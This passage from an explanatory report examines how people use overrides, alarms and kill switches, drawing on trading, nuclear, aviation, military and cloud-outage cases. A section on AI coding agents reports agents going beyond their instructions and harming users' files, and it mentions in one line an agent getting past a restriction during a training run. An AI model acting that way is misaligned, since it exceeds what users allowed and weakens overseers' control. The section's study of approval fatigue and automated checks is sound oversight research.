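In 2022, a mistaken order at Citigroup set off a flash crash in Nordic markets. An EU-wide check of pre-trade controls followed in 2024, and ESMA's briefing draws on it. Most firms had these controls, but their practices differed and were "not always robust". ESMA recommends that firms consider retesting a program whenever they change the logic of its kill switch. It also says that a firm using another company's trading software must be able to suspend it without that company's consent. The briefing is not binding, and it does not report how many firms test their switches or how quickly the switches work.

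More evidence may come from the Netherlands, where the regulator AFM announced in *Expectations for the use of algorithmic trading further clarified* (2026) that it would request annual validation reports from some firms and banks in the third quarter of 2026. In Australia, ASIC has proposed extending its kill switch requirement to trading algorithms and planned to issue the amended rules by 31 March 2026 (ASIC, 2025).

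A useful test would have to include staff, who could run a faulty program in a copy of the trading system without knowing what was wrong with it. The firm would measure how long they took to notice the fault, decide to stop the program and bring the open positions under control. At Knight, such a drill might have revealed before August 2012 that nobody knew when to disconnect SMARS.

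## Do people use an override correctly when they have one?

People who have an override often use it late, and sometimes they override a machine that is working properly. Knight's staff could have disconnected SMARS at any time, but it kept trading for 45 minutes. Much of the research on these mistakes goes back to a paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is mainly about industrial plants with control rooms. She argued that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, including taking over when the automation fails. But the automation now does the routine work that used to keep operators in practice.

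Suppose an operator controlled a furnace by hand for ten years but has only watched a computer do it for the last five. When the computer fails and she takes over, she opens the fuel valve slightly too far, then closes it too far, and the temperature swings up and down. She can't tell whether the fault or her lack of practice is causing the swings. Bainbridge adds that a person usually takes over because something is already wrong, so the job needs more skill than normal.

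The operator also needs to know what the furnace has been doing. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand might come in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly, like the 737 MAX crews, gets no such preparation.

Bainbridge, citing laboratory studies, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. An alarm therefore has to detect problems, and someone has to notice if the alarm breaks. Managers sometimes make operators write down readings to keep them alert, but people can copy numbers without taking them in.

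Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the most operator training. If a plant has a fault every ten years rather than every week, its staff get little practice on the job. The plant then has to pay for that practice, and its managers may see little reason to. Bainbridge ran no experiment of her own, but Strauch, in a later assessment also titled *Ironies of Automation*, judged the problems still unresolved.

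### Automation bias and alarm fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, from errors of commission, in which a person follows the machine's wrong advice.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested how well people catch a computer aid's mistakes in an experiment published in 1999. Eighty students did a simulated flying task that included watching gauges. Some had a computer aid that usually told them when a gauge needed a response, and the others had only the gauges. When the aid missed an event, students using it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it about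 65 per cent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it. Students in a laboratory have less at stake than pilots, so the exact figures may not apply in a cockpit.

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond more slowly, or not at all, after many alarms that needed no action. Christopher Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours and recorded about 5,000 alarms from patient monitors. Of the alarms about a patient's condition, 87 per cent in intensive care and 99 per cent on an ordinary ward needed no action. Nurses responded more slowly the more of these alarms they had heard in the previous two hours. Workload may explain part of the delay, because a nurse with sicker patients hears more alarms and has more to do.

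Reducing both problems at once is difficult. An extra alarm can prevent an error of omission, but if it is usually false, people respond more slowly to other alarms.

### Three Mile Island

Telling people to trust machines less would not always help. Early on 28 March 1979, at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the pumps supplying water that carried heat away from the reactor circuit stopped. A relief valve opened to lower the rising pressure, and the reactor shut down automatically. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The operators thought the valve had closed because a light in the control room went out, but the light showed only that the valve had received the command to close.

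As the pressure fell, emergency pumps started automatically and forced water into the reactor, as they should. But a gauge showed the water rising in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling circuit. The operators had been trained not to let this tank fill up, so within five minutes of the first fault they had switched off one emergency pump and cut back the other. The level was rising because steam forming in the circuit was pushing water up into the tank, even though the reactor was losing water. No instrument showed how much water still covered the fuel, and about half of the core melted.

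The presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident concluded that it would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. The commission also found that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and that there was no system for suppressing the unimportant ones.

Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake in September 1977, but their reactor was at low power and suffered no serious damage. Engineers at the company that designed both reactors asked for clearer instructions to operators, but the instructions did not reach Three Mile Island before the accident there. Afterward, US regulators required operators to check that certain conditions were met before cutting back emergency cooling. Such a rule keeps the override available but makes it harder for operators to use when they have misread the situation.

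### Citigroup's 711 warnings

A misleading display also contributed to Citigroup's mistaken order of 2 May 2022. Two British regulators describe what happened, in the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024). (The PRA is the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and large investment firms.)

A trader in London meant to sell shares worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of their value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order came to $444 billion. The trader checked the order's size in only one field. That field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected, because a data feed was down and the system had priced each unit at −1.

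A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft. Only 18 were visible unless the trader scrolled down. The trader could cancel the whole order or override all the soft warnings with one click, and chose to override them without reading the list.

| Check | Effect on the order | Could the trader dismiss it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limits on the value and number of shares in each company | Cancelled $248 billion | No |
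| Soft warnings | None | Yes, all at once |
| Final confirmation showing about $196 billion | None | Yes |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | Suspended orders worth $163 billion | No, another desk had to release them |

Missing data and closed markets removed another $7 billion. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest, and lost $48 million.

The hard limits were far more effective than the warnings, although they were badly set. They allowed up to $2 billion for each company, so a trader could have ordered the sale of $1.9 billion in each of 200 companies without reaching the limit. A soft warning covered the total, but with the data feed down it showed only a message that the system could not find the value. A hard limit on the total would have cancelled the entire order. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, and the London desk got one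 eleven days after the incident.

The people who were supposed to monitor the trading didn't help stop the order. The team that normally watched such orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not pass on 284 alerts about oversized orders. Another team's software filtered out most of the alerts about suspended orders, and that team emailed the covering desk twenty minutes after the trader had cancelled. The override that worked came from the trader who had dismissed the warnings. The trader noticed a strange figure on a risk screen at 9:07 and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 9:10, about fourteen minutes after placing it.

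A hard limit is clearly better for an order as absurd as this one. It is less useful when the same order could be sensible one day and reckless the next, because then somebody has to judge which it is. Hard limits also need regular review. Citigroup had a control that suspended trading in a share after its price moved 5 per cent. In March 2020, when Covid made prices volatile, the bank raised that threshold to 15 per cent. Nobody reviewed the change until after the incident, and the FCA found that the old setting would have reduced the amount sold.

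### Conflicting orders in the air

People sometimes get a clear warning from a machine and an equally clear order from another person to do the opposite. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which exchanges signals with nearby aircraft. If two aircraft are on course to collide, it tells one crew to climb and the other to descend.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was handling all the traffic while his colleague rested. His conflict warning system was running in a reduced mode, and his main telephone lines were down for maintenance. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision but could not get through to him.

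Forty-three seconds before impact, the Zurich controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, issued an instruction to climb. The controller repeated his order, and the crew kept descending. The Boeing's crew also descended, following their own TCAS instruction. The two aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

If both crews had obeyed TCAS, the aircraft would have moved apart. They would probably also have missed each other if the Boeing had stayed level while the Tupolev descended as the controller had ordered. The danger arose because one crew followed TCAS while the other followed the controller. German investigators found that the international rules and the manuals for such a conflict were incomplete and partly contradictory.

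Pilots had already received conflicting instructions from a controller and TCAS in a near miss over Japan on 31 January 2001. The controller mixed up two Japan Airlines flights and told the wrong one to descend. TCAS told it to climb, but the captain followed the controller, while the other aircraft descended as its own TCAS instructed. The first crew dived at the last moment to avoid a collision, and about 100 people were injured. Japan's investigators asked for a clear international rule, but their final report appeared only in July 2002, after the Überlingen collision. In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization told pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller orders the opposite.

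The rule takes away the controller's power to override the machine. This makes sense because the two TCAS units coordinate their instructions, while the controller does not know what those instructions are unless a pilot reports them.

### Patriot and Aegis

The US military has tried opposite approaches to the same problem. Kahn and colleagues compare the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, two air-defence systems that work in much the same way. In some modes of both systems a person decides whether to fire, and in others the system fires by itself unless a person stops it.

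Army guidance from 2002 made automatic firing the default for Patriot, because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Critics said the training relied too much on rote drills and taught too little judgement. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people.

Accounts differ on how much the crews decided. The news site Breaking Defense reports that Patriot batteries were in automatic mode when one shot down the Tornado. Kahn and colleagues say that in some of that year's incidents a person confirmed the mistaken target. The difference may have mattered little in practice. John Hawley, an Army psychologist with 35 years' experience of Patriot, argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

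After the Tornado's loss, the Army put the launchers on standby but left the computer in automatic mode so that it could keep tracking threats. When a false missile warning appeared, an officer ordered his crews to bring their launchers "to ready". He wanted them to prepare to fire, but the order reconnected the launchers to the computer, which immediately fired at the F-18. The soldiers had an override in place but did not understand what lifting it would do.

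The Navy has several sailors identify an aircraft, even when Aegis could do it automatically, and warns them in training that the equipment may be wrong. But in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner while fighting Iranian vessels, killing nearly 300 people. Kahn and colleagues say that Aegis had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, while the crew reported a descending military one.

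Patriot crews accepted wrong information from their system, and the Vincennes crew failed to accept correct information from theirs. These disasters suggest that training influences which mistakes people make, but a handful of cases from two wars cannot show which approach is safer.

### How often people approve an AI agent's requests

Many AI agents ask for permission before they change a file or run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 97 per cent of these requests. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 per cent.

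If 97 requests in 100 are harmless, a careful user should approve 97, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To test whether people were checking, Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 testers for a coding study and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. About 17 per cent refused when the command came early in a session, compared with about 5 per cent when it came after 50 or more requests. This decline is consistent with alarm fatigue.

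An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Requiring a tester's approval as well would have raised that only to 89.6 per cent, because testers refused just six of the commands the check missed.

Anthropic published the study to support making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk. In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic found that the check missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases of an agent going beyond its instructions. The company still recommends that people review risky changes to important systems.

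People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The participants, 113 people without software backgrounds, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, another had an automated reviewer, and the rest set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

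The rule-setters blocked about 40 per cent of the unwanted actions, 20 percentage points less than the group that approved each action and 14.5 points less than the group with the automated reviewer. Most rule-setters had postponed the decision, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group. A "never" rule would have worked like Citigroup's hard limits, but "ask" produced another warning that people could click past.

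Yan's participants may have caught more than Anthropic's testers because they made fewer decisions, and those were about everyday actions described in plain language. More than a third of the actions were also unwanted, which gave participants a reason to stay alert. Anthropic's testers had to spot a single dangerous command among many harmless ones, which is closer to the rare fault Bainbridge had in mind.

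Many users avoid permission requests altogether. Anthropic says that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that the share grows with experience. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request gave too little information for them to judge it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) warns that commercial agents rely heavily on user approval, and that the only alternative is often an automated reviewer that users have little control over.

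### What helps people use an override well?

The usual remedies for misuse of an override are more training, better procedures and better design. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) questions how heavily engineers rely on these remedies, because they can make the problem worse. The rote drills given to Patriot missile crews may be an example.

Some experimental evidence supports drills in which the automation fails. In a 2008 study by Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey, 24 people used a computer aid to diagnose faults in a simulated plant. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly. The study was small and does not show how long the effect lasts. Bainbridge pointed out that no simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, so she recommended teaching general strategies rather than specific responses.

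The case for clear displays comes mostly from accidents. At Three Mile Island and at Citigroup, people acted on displays that showed false or incomplete information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval requests from AI agents in commercial use show only a line of raw code. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests showing users whether they could undo an action, and giving stronger warnings when undoing it would be difficult.

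People seem to exercise judgement when they can understand the choice. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes, though perhaps for reasons other than safety. But more prominent warnings may not be enough. Kahn and colleagues report that Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 to add alerts and checks meant to keep drivers attentive, and that four months later US regulators opened an investigation that covered the update.

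Someone also needs clear authority to stop the system. Gaube and colleagues offer a template for organisations to record who monitors a system, what information they receive, and when they may halt it. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. Filling it in for the hiring case revealed that two people shared responsibility in a way that might let each leave the decision to the other. The researchers say that oversight should be judged by how much harm it prevents, but they did not measure this.

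There is even less direct evidence about removing penalties for false alarms, but the argument for it is strong. By the formula given earlier, a company that would lose 99 times as much from a missed fault as from a needless stop should want a stop whenever a fault is more than 1 per cent likely. But if the operator expects equal blame for either mistake, she has reason to wait until a fault is more likely than not. Removing the blame for needless stops brings her interests closer to the company's. But if stopping has no consequences for her, she may do it too readily, like the airport workers who use the emergency button as an ordinary switch.

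## What happens when responders improvise an override during an incident?

Responders improvise when no existing override fits the fault, or when they can't reach the one that does. The fullest accounts come from companies that run large online services. These companies often publish a timeline within days of an outage, but they decide what their accounts include. When the magazine Communications of the ACM asked Facebook about the faulty tool behind its 2021 outage, the company would not say anything beyond what was in its blog post.

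Switching off an online service doesn't put it in a safe state, because the downtime itself harms users. OpenAI could halt the training run in which an agent got past a restriction in September 2026, but responders to an outage have to stop the faulty part and restore everything else.

### Facebook, October 2021

On 4 October 2021, during routine maintenance, someone at Facebook entered a command meant to check the capacity of the network linking the company's data centres. The command disconnected all of them. According to Facebook (2021), an automatic audit should have blocked it, but the audit tool had a bug.

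According to *The Router Change That Deleted Facebook* (2026), the first outside sign came at about 15:40 UTC, when the internet company Cloudflare noticed a burst of changes in the routes to Facebook's network. By 15:58 there was no route to the servers that browsers use to find Facebook. The servers were still running, but Facebook had designed them to withdraw from the internet if they lost contact with the data centres. This design makes sense when one location has a bad connection, but that day every location lost contact at once, so all the servers withdrew.

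Engineers could not reach the data centres remotely to reverse the change because their normal connection used the failed network and the backup was also down. The loss of the address servers also broke many of the tools they would have used to investigate. Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021) adds that employees lost their email and that their badges no longer opened the offices.

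Facebook finally sent engineers to the data centres. This was also slow, because the buildings are hard to enter and the equipment is hard to alter even with physical access. Once inside, the engineers confirmed the cause and reconnected the network. The outage lasted nearly six hours.

### OpenAI, December 2024

OpenAI runs its servers in hundreds of groups called clusters. In each cluster, a few control servers manage the machines that do the work, such as answering ChatGPT users. On 11 December 2024, OpenAI installed a monitoring program meant to make its services more reliable. The program caused every machine to send demanding requests to the control servers, which overloaded them in most of the large clusters. OpenAI had tested the program, but on a cluster too small to show the problem.

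OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* gives the times, in Pacific time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:51 pm | Installation begins across the clusters |
| 3:13 pm | Alerts reach engineers |
| 3:16 pm | Engineers identify the cause, and customers start to notice problems |
| 3:20 pm | Installation finishes |
| 3:27 pm | Engineers begin moving traffic away from affected clusters |
| 3:40 pm | The outage is at its worst |
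| 4:36 pm | The first cluster recovers |
| 7:38 pm | All clusters have recovered |

The obvious fix was to remove the program, but the command had to go through the control servers, which were too busy to accept it. Engineers therefore made the clusters smaller to reduce the number of requests, blocked new requests from reaching the control servers, and added more control servers, all at the same time. Together these measures freed enough capacity to remove the program. OpenAI doesn't say which helped most.

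Detection took 22 minutes from the start of the installation, and diagnosis took another three. The first cluster recovered 80 minutes after the diagnosis, and the last took more than four hours. Faster diagnosis would have saved at most three minutes, but faster detection might have let engineers halt the installation partway. The machines had kept temporary copies of the addresses they used to find one another, which hid the failures until those copies expired.

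*Quick takes on the recent OpenAI public incident write-up* (2024), a post on the software-failure blog Surfing Complexity, warns that responders' uncertainty is easy to overlook afterwards. It cites the safety researcher Richard Cook's remark that everything practitioners do is a gamble. Trying three measures at once was a sensible gamble, since OpenAI's engineers knew the cause but not which measure would restore their access.

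OpenAI admitted that it had no mechanism to guarantee access to overloaded control servers. It promised to build one that would work "in any circumstances" and to deliberately deploy bad changes to test whether its systems would detect and reverse them.

### Cloudflare, November and December 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and filters out attacks. On 18 November 2025, an oversized data file crashed its software, and many of those sites showed error pages. Engineers at first suspected an attack, according to *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025). The system produced a new file every five minutes, sometimes good and sometimes bad, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page, which ran on another company's equipment, also went down by coincidence.

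The first errors appeared at 11:28 UTC. Engineers tried limiting and redirecting traffic, without success. At 13:05 they routed two important services around the newest version of the failing software, which reduced the errors before anyone was sure of the cause. They stopped distributing the file at 14:24 and replaced it with an older one by 14:30, which ended most of the outage. Cloudflare promised, among other improvements, more kill switches that would work across its whole network.

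Seventeen days later, an existing kill switch caused another outage. Cloudflare was hurrying to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, by gradually increasing how much of each web request its firewall could examine. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, and nobody needed it at the time, so staff turned it off with the firewall's kill switch. They had used the switch several times before and followed the written procedure. But this tool ran through an "execute" rule, a type that triggers another group of rules, and nobody had used the kill switch on that type before.

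The kill switch correctly skipped the rule. Another part of the software then looked for the rule's results, found none, and failed. This mistake had been in the code for years.

The change reached servers around the world within about a minute of 08:47 UTC on 5 December, and automatic alerts followed at 08:50. Engineers reversed it at 09:11, and traffic was back to normal at 09:12, so most of the delay came between the alerts and the reversal. Cloudflare (2025) says the outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28 per cent of its web traffic. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) says that in both outages the company's own security controls kept staff from tools they needed, and that some internal systems were also down.

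The kill switch was designed in beforehand, but it was as untested on this type of rule as an improvised override would have been. It had worked before, which gave staff confidence but didn't show that it would work here. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) still defends kill switches, arguing that every system eventually behaves unexpectedly and responders need as many ways as possible to change what it is doing.

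Cloudflare spent the next few months revising how it makes and reverses changes. According to Cloudflare, most internal settings now reach the network in stages and are reversed automatically if errors rise. If the software can't read new data, it keeps using the last version that worked. If there is no such version, each function either blocks traffic or lets it through unchecked, as Cloudflare decided in advance. The company says this work would have prevented both outages.

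### Access that does not depend on the failing system

At all three companies, the tools for fixing the fault depended partly on the systems that had failed. The usual remedy is a separate way to get into those systems, which engineers call "break-glass" access.

Google's *Emergency Response*, a chapter on how its engineers handle outages, describes a case where such access was already in place. A faulty settings change went out worldwide on a Friday and made almost all of Google's public services crash repeatedly. Many internal tools also failed. Some engineers moved to secure rooms that had a backup connection to the live systems, and separate communication channels kept working. Google says its backup tools did well, though engineers should have practised with them more. But services began to recover within five minutes mainly because the engineer who had made the change happened to see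 colleagues complaining and reversed it.

Facebook's backup connection failed along with the main one. The most direct way to find such a weakness is to cut the main connection on purpose. Responders also need a backup way to communicate. In February 2017, a fault logged 350 million people out of their Google accounts. Google's teams had expected to manage the incident over Google's own chat and video services, according to *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, by Walcer, Guliani and colleagues.

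Emergency access also gives intruders another way in. Facebook argued after its outage that better everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare failure. That reasonably justifies strong doors and locked equipment, but it doesn't explain why the backup connection failed. A company can guard a separate route just as strictly as the main one. Cloudflare used to restrict emergency access to a handful of people with few tools. It has since built backup routes for 18 key services and opened them to more staff, even though a break-in could badly damage a security company.

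### General-purpose mitigations

Responders need less improvisation if they have a few controls that work against many faults. An article produced with Google for the publisher O'Reilly calls these generic mitigations. They include:

- Rolling back to an earlier version of the software or data.
- Draining traffic, which means sending users' requests to a location that still works.
- Turning off a feature, or doing less work for each request.
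- Isolating the machine, user or data that triggers the fault.

The main advantage of overrides such as draining traffic to another location is that responders can use them before they fully understand the problem. Suppose a team needs an hour to find a fault and ten minutes to repair it. If it can drain the traffic in five minutes, users wait five minutes instead of seventy, and the team can investigate afterwards. The team still has to know roughly what kind of fault it faces, because draining traffic is useless if the next location is about to receive the same bad software.

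Draining worked well when a bug in Google's automation erased the disks of machines at small sites around the world. Engineers redirected users to larger sites and switched off the automation. All the traffic was redirected within an hour, although rebuilding most of the erased machines took three days. The engineers could redirect all the traffic because Google had given the larger sites enough capacity to carry it.

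Turning off a new feature helped Google recover in June 2025, after the feature crashed many of its cloud services. Google had released the feature in stages, but the faulty part didn't run until a later change triggered it. *When Red Buttons Arent Enough* (Congdon, 2025) quotes Google's report as saying that the new code came with a "red-button" for turning it off. Cyber Security News reports that engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and had used the button within 40. Most regions recovered within two hours. One large region took longer because its restarting servers overwhelmed a database.

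An override prepared in advance can still fail if nobody has tested it. In a planned exercise, Google blocked access to one database out of a hundred and accidentally cut users off from important systems. Engineers tried to undo the change, but the rollback procedure had never been tested, and it failed. They then restored access within an hour using a method they had already tested. The comparison is unusually direct because both attempts took place during the same incident, but it is a single case.

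### Applying emergency changes in stages

An override applied to every server at once can break them all. If Cloudflare had first used its kill switch on 1 per cent of its servers, the same fault might have affected about 0.28 per cent of its traffic, provided its monitors could detect errors on so few machines. The alerts took three minutes in December, so a three-minute trial might have been long enough to reveal the fault.

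Making an automated change gradually can limit the damage if it goes wrong. On 20 February 2026, a Cloudflare cleanup program began deleting blocks of customers' internet addresses by mistake (Tuber and Trumic, 2026, *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*). It worked through the list gradually, and an engineer shut it down after 50 minutes, when about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks were offline. At that rate, it would have taken over three hours to remove them all. Bringing the addresses back took another four hours and seventeen minutes after the shutdown, partly because the program had also deleted some of the settings needed to restore them.

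Staging delays the fix for everyone in the later stages. When a service is completely down, a five-minute trial adds five minutes to the outage. Responders may reasonably skip the trial if they are returning to a version that worked an hour ago, but if they are guessing, a short trial is usually worth the wait. Knight Capital's harmful repair was such a guess, and trying it on one server first might have shown that it spread the fault.

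### Drills

Facebook regularly runs "storm drills", in which it takes a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. The drills helped staff restore services at the end of its 2021 outage. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of traffic could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. Staff had practised this kind of restart and brought services back gradually without another major failure. But they had never practised losing the network that linked the data centres, and the drills didn't help them regain access.

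Cloudflare held an emergency access drill with more than 200 staff on 7 April 2026. It hasn't published how long they took or what went wrong, so the drill proves little about how they would do in a real outage.

Most of the evidence for drills is companies' own accounts of what helped them. Nobody in these cases compared similar teams with and without practice. Drills are also risky, as Google's database exercise showed, but the risk is easier to accept when the engineers who planned the exercise are at their desks and ready to stop it.

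### The case for improvisation

Designers can't prepare for every fault, and Google says systems break in ways nobody could have imagined. Responders therefore need the freedom to try something new. Walcer and colleagues recall a Google engineer who prevented a major outage by unplugging a desktop computer before a bad change could spread from it.

Engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had to improvise far more on the night of 19 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to two automatic programs that interfered with each other and erased the internet address of a widely used database service. The automation couldn't repair this, so engineers restored the address by hand at 2:25 am, more than two and a half hours after the fault began.

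That exposed a second problem. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost its regular contact with many of them and tried to re-establish it with all of them at once. The attempts took so long that they expired before finishing and had to be queued again. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers tried several other fixes before they slowed incoming work and restarted selected machines, which cleared the queues. By 5:28 am the system was in contact with all its servers again.

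Later that morning, an automatic health check kept taking working equipment out of service because new machines had not yet received their network settings. Engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36 am, and the equipment returned to service. The safeguard was working as AWS had designed it, but the engineers overrode it because they could see it was acting on misleading signals.

The case for improvisation is weaker when the problem can be foreseen. AWS's exact sequence of faults may have been hard to predict, but the company could have expected trouble during a restart. OpenAI's servers strained the network by all downloading files at once, Google's servers overloaded a database in June 2025, and a backlog of logins slowed Cloudflare's control panel in November. Facebook had prepared for this kind of surge without knowing what would cause it.

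AI services may need more improvisation than other online services. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), which analyses incidents at Microsoft, found that people rather than automatic monitors detected 38.3 per cent of incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7 per cent in other services. The harm from generative AI incidents also took about 70 per cent longer to stop, on average. Incidents with the same underlying cause sometimes needed different types of fix, which makes it harder to write a procedure in advance.

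An improvised measure can still be worse than waiting. During a fifteen-minute YouTube outage in 2016, engineers tried a risky way of reducing the load, and it caused further failures. Walcer and colleagues conclude that the risk of a measure should match the severity of the outage. Suppose an untested measure has a 60 per cent chance of ending an outage in five minutes, and otherwise adds an hour to it. If the outage would end by itself after fifteen minutes, the measure raises the expected length to:

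0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 75 = 33 minutes

If it would last four hours, the measure cuts the expected length by almost half:

0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 300 = 123 minutes

Responders rarely know these numbers during an outage, but they can often tell whether a measure would be easy to undo. After its October outage, AWS switched off the faulty address automation worldwide pending a fix and began building tests for the kind of recovery its engineers had worked out that night.

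## Are overrides added after an incident as good as those designed in?

After an outage, a company can turn what its engineers improvised into a permanent control, as AWS began to do after its October 2025 outage. Many engineers consider such additions second best and say that safety has to be built in from the start. Some of the evidence for this view comes from studies that count the causes of past accidents, but those counts don't show whether overrides added later work less well than those designed in.

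### Counting the causes of accidents

*Out of control* (2003), a guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), examines 34 incidents in which a control system failed. The analysis dates from the first edition, in 1995, but HSE said in 2003 that its lessons still applied. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the primary causes as percentages, from which the number of incidents with each cause can be calculated.

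| Primary cause | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification (the description of what the system must do) | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after the system entered service | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

Specification, design and implementation account for about 60 per cent of these failures, so most originated before the systems began operating. This is a good reason to specify systems carefully, but much weaker evidence about whether to add an override later. The original specification was inadequate in 15 cases, which is a reason to correct systems once somebody discovers the problem. A later change caused the failure in seven cases, which shows that corrections can be dangerous too, although this category covers all changes, not only safety improvements.

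We also can't tell from the shares which activity is riskier, because nobody counted the specifications and changes that caused no trouble. Suppose the incidents came from 1,000 plants, all of which had a specification and 200 of which later changed their control systems. Specifications would then have failed at 1.5 per cent of plants (15 of 1,000) and changes at 3.5 per cent (7 of 200). Changing a system would be more than twice as risky as specifying one, even though changes caused fewer than half as many incidents. If all 1,000 plants had made changes, the figure for changes would be 0.7 per cent, and specifying a system would be riskier.

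Choosing one primary cause also takes judgement. If an engineer forgets to specify a shutdown valve and a technician later misses a corroded pipe, an investigator could reasonably blame either mistake. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) warn that attributing an accident to a single cause is usually a serious mistake.

Broader studies of design have similar limits. Several published between 2007 and 2011, including one by Kinnersley and Roelen (2007), traced between 50 and 90 per cent of accidents and incidents to errors at the design stage. This wide range suggests that the share depends heavily on the industry and on what researchers count as a design error. Driscoll, Harrison and colleagues (2008), in *The Role of Design Issues in Work-Related Fatal Injury in Australia*, used coroners' records to assess how design contributed to deaths at work. Those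 records can show a missing guard or a badly placed button, but they don't include workers who survived because of a well-designed stop.

### Cars in which braking cuts the throttle

A better test would compare similar machines, some with an override from the start and some that got it later. Cars nearly allow this comparison. Most new cars have brake-throttle override, which cuts the engine's power when the driver presses the brake, even if the accelerator is stuck down. Some carmakers had it before 2009, and Toyota added it after recalling cars for unintended acceleration.

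*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Accelerator Control Systems* (2012), in which the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed making the feature compulsory, explains how it works. The engine's computer continuously checks both pedals. If the driver brakes while the accelerator is still down, the computer ignores or reduces the accelerator's command, in some cars after a delay of about a second. Some systems also check the car's speed and which pedal the driver pressed first, so that drivers can still use both pedals on purpose, for example to position a trailer.

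Drivers without this feature can usually stop a car with a stuck accelerator, but they may have to press the brake many times harder than usual. Most cars use vacuum from the engine to boost the brakes, and an open throttle weakens that vacuum. Pumping the pedal can use up what remains, and braking gently for a long time overheats the brakes. The old override therefore required strength and good technique from people who were probably panicking.

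On 28 August 2009, four people died near San Diego in a borrowed Lexus ES350, a Toyota model without brake-throttle override. The driver had served in the California Highway Patrol for 19 years. Investigators found evidence that a floor mat had trapped the accelerator, and heat had destroyed parts of the brakes. An earlier customer had reported that the same car accelerated unexpectedly to more than 80 mph. The car had a button instead of an ignition key. Investigators could not tell whether anyone had tried to switch off the engine or shift into neutral, so it is unclear whether those overrides failed or nobody used them.

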